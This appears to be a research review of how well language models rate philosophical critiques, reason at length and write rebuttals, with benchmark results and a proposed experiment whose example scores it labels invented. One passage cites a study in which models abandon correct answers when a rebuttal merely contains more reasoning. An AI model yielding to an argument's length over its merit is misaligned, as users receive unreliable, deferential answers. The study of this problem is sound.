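loss = 0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|

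Here Δ is the difference between two raters' scores. If Cooper finds a critique too unclear to follow, only overall quality and clarity count. For the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, Opus 4's scores differed from hers by 0.9 on overall quality, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. Its average loss over the whole dataset was 0.242.

| Second expert | Critiques also rated by Cooper | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
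|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's ratings were thus about 30% to 50% further from Cooper's than another expert's were. This is good evidence that the best model of 2025 had not reached expert level by these experts' standards. But all four experts worked on the project, and philosophers from another tradition might agree with them less. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest model judges, which could have moved her ratings closer to theirs.

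The researchers also tested whether discussion could settle disagreements. Four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their ratings, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The disagreements had come mainly from different readings of the texts and different views about how much detail a critique needs.

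The experts still disagreed widely in three cases. One was a critique of a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic makeup, by forced relocation if necessary. The critique's objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the experts disagreed about how far anyone proposing this would already have considered that objection.

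Background knowledge causes a similar problem. Another position holds that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally like deafening a newborn. The critique of this position relies on the view that an act is bad only if it is bad for some particular person, and a child selected as an embryo would not otherwise have existed. Many people find this view appealing, but philosophers know serious objections to it, so the critique's rating depends on whether the rater counts those objections. Rating arguments instead of conclusions is less subjective, but some disputes about the conclusion become disputes about how strong an argument is.

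Models wrote about half of the critiques, and these are disproportionately weak and often easy to recognise. Long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well by recognising who wrote a critique, so the scores may overstate how well models judge arguments. But the researchers deliberately included critiques on which the best model judges disagreed, which makes the test harder. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a set of 763 human-written critiques, which removes the easiest clue.

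*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests the problem more directly. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the expert ratings to score critiques without writing out any reasoning first. The model then agreed better with the experts on critiques it hadn't seen. The improvement held after the critiques were rewritten, so recognising their style can't fully explain it.

The researchers take this as evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out an ability models already have. If so, models' apparent weakness in reasoning is partly a failure to use that ability by default. But most of the improvement was on low-quality critiques, and the model may partly have learned that most critiques deserve low scores, which would make its ratings more accurate without improving its grasp of the arguments.

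### Does thinking for longer help?

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, which should help with a mistake like the one about Aunt Dahlia. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without extended thinking. The thinking version did better in six pairs and worse in three, and one pair tied. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. All the differences were 0.015 or less, which is within the margin of error.

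Their best guess is that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. This would also explain why a model can do very well on standard reasoning tests and still misjudge an objection.

However, the comparison measures only what extended thinking adds to ordinary written reasoning. The prompt told every model to think step by step, so the versions without extended thinking also wrote out some reasoning. Opus 4's mistaken rating, for example, came at the end of a page of analysis. Extended thinking added very little for these models, but in four of the ten pairs the two versions were separately trained models, so other differences could have hidden an effect.

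In *ArgBench*, which combines 46 older tasks on argument, Ajjour and colleagues found a similar result for one small model, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Telling the model to think step by step raised its score on tasks about perspective, such as identifying which side an argument supports, from 0.329 to 0.422, where 1 is perfect. Its score on tasks about judging argument quality barely changed, from 0.383 to 0.389.

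A low token limit can also make a reasoning model look like a poor judge. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reports that with 1,024 tokens per rating, most of Qwen3.8-27B's responses ran out in the middle of the reasoning, and the test had to be rerun with four times as many tokens.

### Newer models and a larger dataset

The scores above are for models released by August 2025. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports results up to August 2026 on an enlarged dataset of 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. The best models were still well below the estimated ceiling for judging critiques. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling around August 2027.

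The scoring has also changed, so the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the new score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is 85, because experts don't agree perfectly. A correlation doesn't penalise a model for being too generous to every critique. But it compares critiques of different positions, so a model could still raise its score by recognising weak, model-written text.

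The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines three tests, and judging critiques makes up 60% of the score. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91 (Anthropic, which makes Claude, collaborated on the project). Another 20% comes from a test of whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate two claims as more likely to be true together than one of them alone. The best models were well below the ceiling on this test too.

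The last 20% consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. Another Claude model, Fable 5, got 98% of these right. Decision theory is also one of the subjects in the critique dataset, so unfamiliarity with philosophy is a poor explanation for the models' weaker results on that dataset. The contrast is consistent with models doing best where answers can be checked, but choosing among listed options is also easier than rating a critique on a continuous scale.

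### Comparing whole arguments

Other studies ask models to judge complete arguments and usually compare their judgments with the opinions of untrained people. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models on 13,952 pairs of arguments about 20 topics. A crowd worker had judged each pair separately on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, choosing the better argument or declaring a tie.

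The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, matched the crowd workers' choices 52.9% of the time. Random answers matched 35.8% of the time, and always giving the most common answer, regardless of the arguments, matched 46.9%, about six points below the model. On dialectical quality, which includes dealing with counterarguments, the gap was similar, with the model matching 53.0% of the time and the most common answer 46.8%.

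The model looked better when Ocampo and colleagues used all the choices to rank the arguments. Its quality scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the human ones, compared with 0.10 for the constant answer, so Llama's choices do reflect to some extent which arguments people prefer. Only one person judged each pair, so we can't tell how often a second person would have agreed. Even a perfect judge of arguments might have matched far fewer than 100% of the choices.

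Asking Llama to consider the parts of each kind of quality step by step made no clear difference, but it had to reply with a single label, so it couldn't write out its reasoning. This makes the result weaker evidence about thinking than the expert ratings are.

A model's verdict on a whole debate is also hard to interpret, because it can reflect several things. The two model judges in Carro and colleagues' study seemed to disagree, but one had to say who won and the other to compare the quality of the arguments, so both can be right. A win in front of a model judge therefore doesn't establish that the winner had the better arguments.

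### Writing a counterargument

A model could recognise a good objection without being able to write one. The model-written critiques in the expert dataset are disproportionately weak, but the researchers picked many of them because they were hard to judge, so they don't represent what models usually write.

Cooper and colleagues report that expert raters noticed models occasionally seemed to make a correct point by accident, because the text that followed showed they hadn't understood it. The raters disagreed about how much credit to give in these cases. Suppose an answer on approval voting says that voters may still vote tactically, then explains that ballots with many names are confusing. A checklist would record that the answer raised the tactical objection, even though the explanation suggests that the model didn't understand it.

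Automatic measures can easily give such text misleading scores. Ajjour and colleagues score generated text, including counterarguments, by how similar its meaning is to a reference text, and acknowledge that this measure has limitations. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1 scored around 0.8 on the generation tasks, by far their highest scores in the benchmark. But a counterargument can share the reference's subject and vocabulary and still miss its point, while an original objection stronger than the reference may score lower.

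The paragraph labels in Kim and colleagues' essay study are another possible source of evidence. They distinguish paragraphs that state a counterclaim, concede a point or rebut one, so they can show how much room a writer gives to objections, but not whether the writer chose the right ones. An essay could devote two paragraphs to rebutting the claim that approval voting is too complicated and still leave Alice's dilemma unanswered. The labels are also too unreliable for small differences to mean much.

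The enlarged critique dataset allows a better test. Cooper and colleagues ask one model to write a new critique of a position, then give a second model the rubric and the existing critiques of that position with their expert ratings, so it can rate the new critique by comparison. They describe the ratings as fairly accurate and hope to add this test to the index. It would measure how strong an objection is instead of how closely it resembles a reference, but it depends on a judge that is less reliable than an expert. If the writer and judge share a blind spot, such as the one about premise 1, the judge could also give high ratings to flawed critiques.

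### When should a model change its mind?

Work that Musi and colleagues cite suggests that a model that judges objections badly might also respond badly when a user raises one. A model that changes its answer after reading a one-sided argument may be open-minded, or it may be giving a weak argument too much weight. Counting how often models change their answers can't distinguish the two.

The rubric for the critiques defines the product of centrality and strength as a change in belief. A reader who fully believed the position should be about 75% confident after reading a critique with a product of 0.25, other things being equal. By this standard, a model that responds sensibly would change its confidence a little after a weak critique and a lot after a strong one.

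The first critique, that premise 1 already contains an "ought", should barely affect a defender of the Aunt Dahlia argument, but the second, about premise 2, should make her give it up. A model is too easily persuaded if it gives up the argument after reading the first critique, and too stubborn if it still defends the argument after reading the second. Opus 4's rating of the first critique suggests that it would be too easily persuaded, but a model may be better or worse at defending a position against a critique than at rating the critique.

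## What experiment would separate the explanations?

A model may leave Alice's dilemma out of its answer because the objection was missing from its training data, because training made the model unlikely to raise it, or because the model fails to identify it as important. The answer looks the same in each case. To find the cause, researchers have to change one of these factors, hold everything else fixed and see whether the arguments get deeper. So far, they have mostly changed training or prompts to restore variety. Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind that measures depth on contested questions.

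An intervention can improve a model's answers without showing why they were shallow. If the answers improve when a user asks for objections, the model was already able to give better ones, but any of several training stages could have kept it from doing so unprompted. Changing the training itself gives better evidence about the cause but is much more expensive.

### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

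Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how assistants write and also what they tend to write about. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to keep the first lesson and block the second. They treat an answer y to a prompt x as the result of choosing some content z and then putting it into words:

P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

Here R is how often each kind of content appears, and Q is how the model writes about it. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls both toward the example answers, while the new method changes only Q. If the new method worked perfectly on arguments, the tuned model would raise Alice's dilemma as often as the base model did, but in an assistant's style.

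The researchers add short tags for things like topic and location to the pretraining text, so the model learns to write tags before each passage. The fine-tuning examples have tags too, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so it should keep roughly the mix of tags it learned in pretraining. When someone uses the model, it writes some tags and then an answer that fits them.

The researchers trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters and had them write stories. A judge model labelled each story on eight attributes, such as genre and location, and the researchers measured variety as the average entropy of the labels, which rises when stories are spread more evenly over more labels. The largest base model scored 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 6.88, but the new method kept it at 8.30, avoiding about 85% of the drop. Average accuracy on standard tests was almost identical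 (62.3% and 62.4%).

In another experiment in the same paper, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics wrote a narrower range of stories. The sets were the same size, so the narrow examples very probably caused the narrow output. This supports imitation as a cause of sameness, which the comparison of Olmo 3's training routes could only suggest. The models had no preference tuning, so the experiment can't show how much that stage would add.

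More varied stories aren't necessarily better. One story, tagged with Baghdad and a man called Mir Hussein, introduces a woman named Amira who is drawn to a shadowy figure, then calls the pair Mir Hussein and Abbey. To deepen arguments, the tags would probably have to describe the objection that an answer takes up. The researchers suggest similar tags for the key idea of a mathematical proof, but haven't tried them. Developers also can't easily add the method to an existing model. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained without tags scored 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning.

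### Asking a finished model for more

Verbalized sampling is a prompting method that asks a model for several answers with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tried it on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at each stage of post-training. With an ordinary prompt, the diversity score was 22.5% for the base model and 5.3% after preference tuning. With verbalized sampling, the preference-tuned model scored about 15%, or two thirds of the base model's score. The weights were the same under both prompts, so the tuned model could still produce much of the variety it didn't show by default.

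Asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for a list. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, Zhang and colleagues' models covered 10% of the correct answers when asked for one at a time, 64% when asked for a list and 67% when asked for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from adding probabilities. With up to 50 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage fell from 89.8% with a plain list to 84.3% with probabilities, while a small Llama model's rose from 88.6% to 89.8%.

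None of these tasks requires a reply to an objection. Asking for a longer list can also lower quality: Zhang and colleagues found that poems became more varied but worse as they asked for more per request. Variety leads to depth only if someone can pick out the deep answer. If one answer in a long list raises Alice's dilemma, the reader still has to recognise that it matters. *PRISM* (2026), a training method that shares its name with the prompt collection, gives reinforcement learning a wider range of attempts to learn from. Its reasoning tests are in mathematics and code, where a program can pick out the attempts that work, but nothing comparable exists for contested questions.

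### Training and prompting for better arguments

*ARGUS* (2026) plans an argument for a particular audience, finds evidence for it and revises the draft, keeping the version that a model evaluator scores highest. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the underlying model, its win rate was between 62.5% and 81.7% on three collections of arguments. The evaluator scores qualities such as persuasiveness, coherence, accuracy and balance, so a draft could score highly without answering the strongest objection. The system also changes planning, evidence and revision together, so its success doesn't show which of these the underlying model lacked.

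Replies to peer reviewers are a closer test of rebuttal, because the reviewer supplies the objection. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) compares a direct request for a reply with a system that divides the work among several model-based agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, the system raised the score for rebuttal quality from 3.56 to 4.07 and for specificity from 3.77 to 4.49. Both methods used the same model, so its training can't explain the difference, and at least part of the weakness in the direct replies came from how the model went about the task. Weaker models gained more, which fits the idea that a good procedure can partly make up for weak reasoning. But an author replying to a reviewer can look up the answer in the paper, which isn't possible when defending a contested position such as utilitarianism.

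*RebuttalAgent* (2026) trains a model to write these replies instead. The paper fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on examples that other models helped write, then uses reinforcement learning in which the fine-tuned model scores its own reasoning and replies. A model that misjudges objections could reward its own mistakes this way, as Claude Opus 4 might have if it had graded its own analysis of the Aunt Dahlia argument.

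Asking for objections can also make a text worse. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), 12 models revised paragraphs from research papers. None of them added unfounded qualifications when asked only to polish a paragraph. When asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some, and this request produced more of them than other mentions of review did. A model asked for the strongest objection to approval voting might therefore weaken its claim without answering the objection.

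### A design with 480 answers

The following experiment is an illustration, and all its scores are invented. Experts choose 40 contested questions and write down the strongest objection to each of the main positions. Four checkpoints of one open model then answer every question: the base model, and the model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint receives three prompts:

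- Plain question: should approval voting replace the ordinary system?
- Objection requested: the same question, plus a request for the strongest objection to the answer and a reply to it.
- Objection supplied: the same question with a position to defend and the experts' objection to it, which the model has to answer.

This gives 40 × 4 × 3 = 480 answers. Cooper and colleagues report that rating a short position and critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes, so an expert would need 40 to 120 hours to rate all 480. A second expert could rate a sample to check how closely the two agree.

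OLMo 2 would suit this design because its checkpoints form a single sequence and its training text is public. Olmo 3 is newer, but its Instruct route mixes two rounds of fine-tuning.

The experts could score each answer as

depth = o × r

where o is how serious the objection in the answer is compared with the strongest one on the list, and r is how much of that objection's force the reply removes. Both run from 0 to 1. An answer that raises the best objection and then ignores it scores 0. One that fully answers an objection half as serious as the best scores 0.5. A writer can also remove an objection's force by narrowing the claim, provided that the narrower claim is still worth making. When the prompt supplies the objection, o is 1 and only the reply counts.

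| Explanation | Plain question | Objection requested | Objection supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument missing from the pretraining text | Low at every checkpoint | Low at every checkpoint | Can be high |
| Argument rare in the pretraining text | Low at every checkpoint | Higher | High |
| Imitation of example answers | Falls at supervised fine-tuning | Mostly stays high | High |
| Preference tuning | Falls at preference tuning | Mostly stays high | High |
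| Weak reasoning | Low at every checkpoint | Low at every checkpoint | Low at every checkpoint |

If arguments become shallower during preference tuning, the experiment can't show whether the developer intended the change. Missing data could also look like weak reasoning if the pretraining text lacks both the objection and the facts needed to answer it.

These 480 answers test the pretraining explanation only indirectly, because all four checkpoints share the same pretraining text. A direct test would change that text. The researchers could pick 20 of the 40 questions at random, add documents that discuss those objections near the end of base training, and repeat the later stages unchanged. Adding documents this late produced most of the effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment. If missing text is the problem, answers should deepen on those 20 questions and much less on the others. Testing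 the new checkpoints would add another 480 answers.

### When two causes act together

Suppose the average depth scores came out like this:

| Checkpoint | Plain question | Objection requested | Objection supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| After preference tuning | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Depth falls by 0.20 at preference tuning with the plain question, but by only 0.05 when the prompt requests an objection. Preference tuning has therefore mostly changed the model's default behavior. But even when given the best objection, the model leaves nearly half of that objection's force unanswered at both checkpoints, which preference tuning can't explain. This model would have both a shallow default and weak reasoning, and correcting the default would raise its score only to about 0.5.

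Imitation and preference tuning could both contribute, in which case depth should fall at each stage. The sizes of the two falls wouldn't reliably show how much each stage contributes, because preference tuning can remove only what fine-tuning has left. To separate the two effects, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the base model on answers by people and another on answers by models, then give both the same preference tuning. If preference tuning reduces depth more in the copy trained on people's answers, the two stages remove some of the same arguments, and the order of training hides part of the effect of preference tuning.

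Pretraining and preference tuning may also interact. If raters favour familiar text, preference tuning should cut rare objections more than common ones. Because OLMo 2's pretraining text is public, researchers could estimate how often each objection appears in it and check whether preference tuning reduces depth of argument most on the questions with the rarest objections.

Forty questions are enough to detect only fairly large effects. If the change between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the margin of error on the average change is 1.96 × 0.3 / √40, or about 0.09, so a fall of 0.20 would be detectable but one of 0.05 could be chance. One answer per question and prompt would also usually miss an objection that appears in one answer out of 50. The researchers could generate 20 answers for every combination, 9,600 in all, and have a model check only whether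 each one mentions the listed objection. Models are fairly reliable at this kind of matching, judging by Kim and colleagues' check against human labels.

### Making the checkpoints comparable

Base models follow instructions poorly, so the prompt has to show them a few example questions and answers. The other checkpoints should see the same examples, or the examples might explain the difference. A base model may also copy the form of a rebuttal from examples that include one, or leave rebuttals out if the examples have none. Running the test with and without rebuttals in the examples would show how much this affects the scores. Even the opening words can matter, as they did in Fortier and colleagues' work on metaphors.

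Sampling settings raise a similar problem. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every checkpoint, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the base model's output less varied than it would be in normal use. Karouzos and colleagues also searched the post-training data for passages from their test questions and found an overlap of at most 2% for nine of the 15 tasks, but 7% to 30% for the other six. This experiment would need a similar search, because a model that has seen an expert's answer to one of the 40 questions may just repeat it.

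Longer answers look deeper and have more room for a reply. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compares the four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on a subset of prompts where answer lengths match. In these preregistered comparisons, variety still fell at every stage. The same control would help in a study of depth, but it could hide a real effect if tuning makes arguments shallow by making them short, so researchers would need to report results with and without it.

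The design relies on human experts because automatic evaluators tend to prefer model-written essays. Every answer here comes from a model, but an automatic evaluator could still prefer an assistant's polished prose to a base model's rougher text. Human experts could have the same preference, and hiding the source, as Cooper and colleagues did, often doesn't disguise a model's writing. An editor could rewrite all the answers in the same plain style, as long as someone then checks that the editing hasn't added or removed any reasons.

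Supplying an objection may also make a model give in. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models abandoned an answer more often when the user's rebuttal contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. They gave in less often when their original answer was right, so they weren't just deferring to the user. The supplied objections should therefore be similar in length, and the experiment could include a weak objection to each position as a control. If a model concedes as much to the weak objection as to the strong one, it isn't judging their quality. This control would add 160 answers, or 13 to 40 hours of work for each expert.

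Researchers can compare prompts on closed models but not training stages, because companies don't release the intermediate checkpoints or the training data. Forty questions and three prompts would produce 120 answers per model, which would take 10 to 30 hours to rate. The scores would show whether Claude or GPT can answer an objection when asked, but not which stage of training made it leave the objection out. Results from a small open model may not identify that stage either. Springer and colleagues compared released Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that stories became more varied with size in base models but less varied in assistants. Weak reasoning might be the main limit on a 7-billion-parameter model, while post-training might be the main limit on a much larger one, so the experiment would need at least two sizes.

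Comparing checkpoints doesn't require human essays, but to judge whether a score of 0.30 is low, we would need people's scores on the same questions. Educated people who haven't been selected for their opinions would be a fairer comparison than the invited contributors in Kim and colleagues' newspaper debates. They should get all three prompts too, since people may also leave out objections until asked for them.
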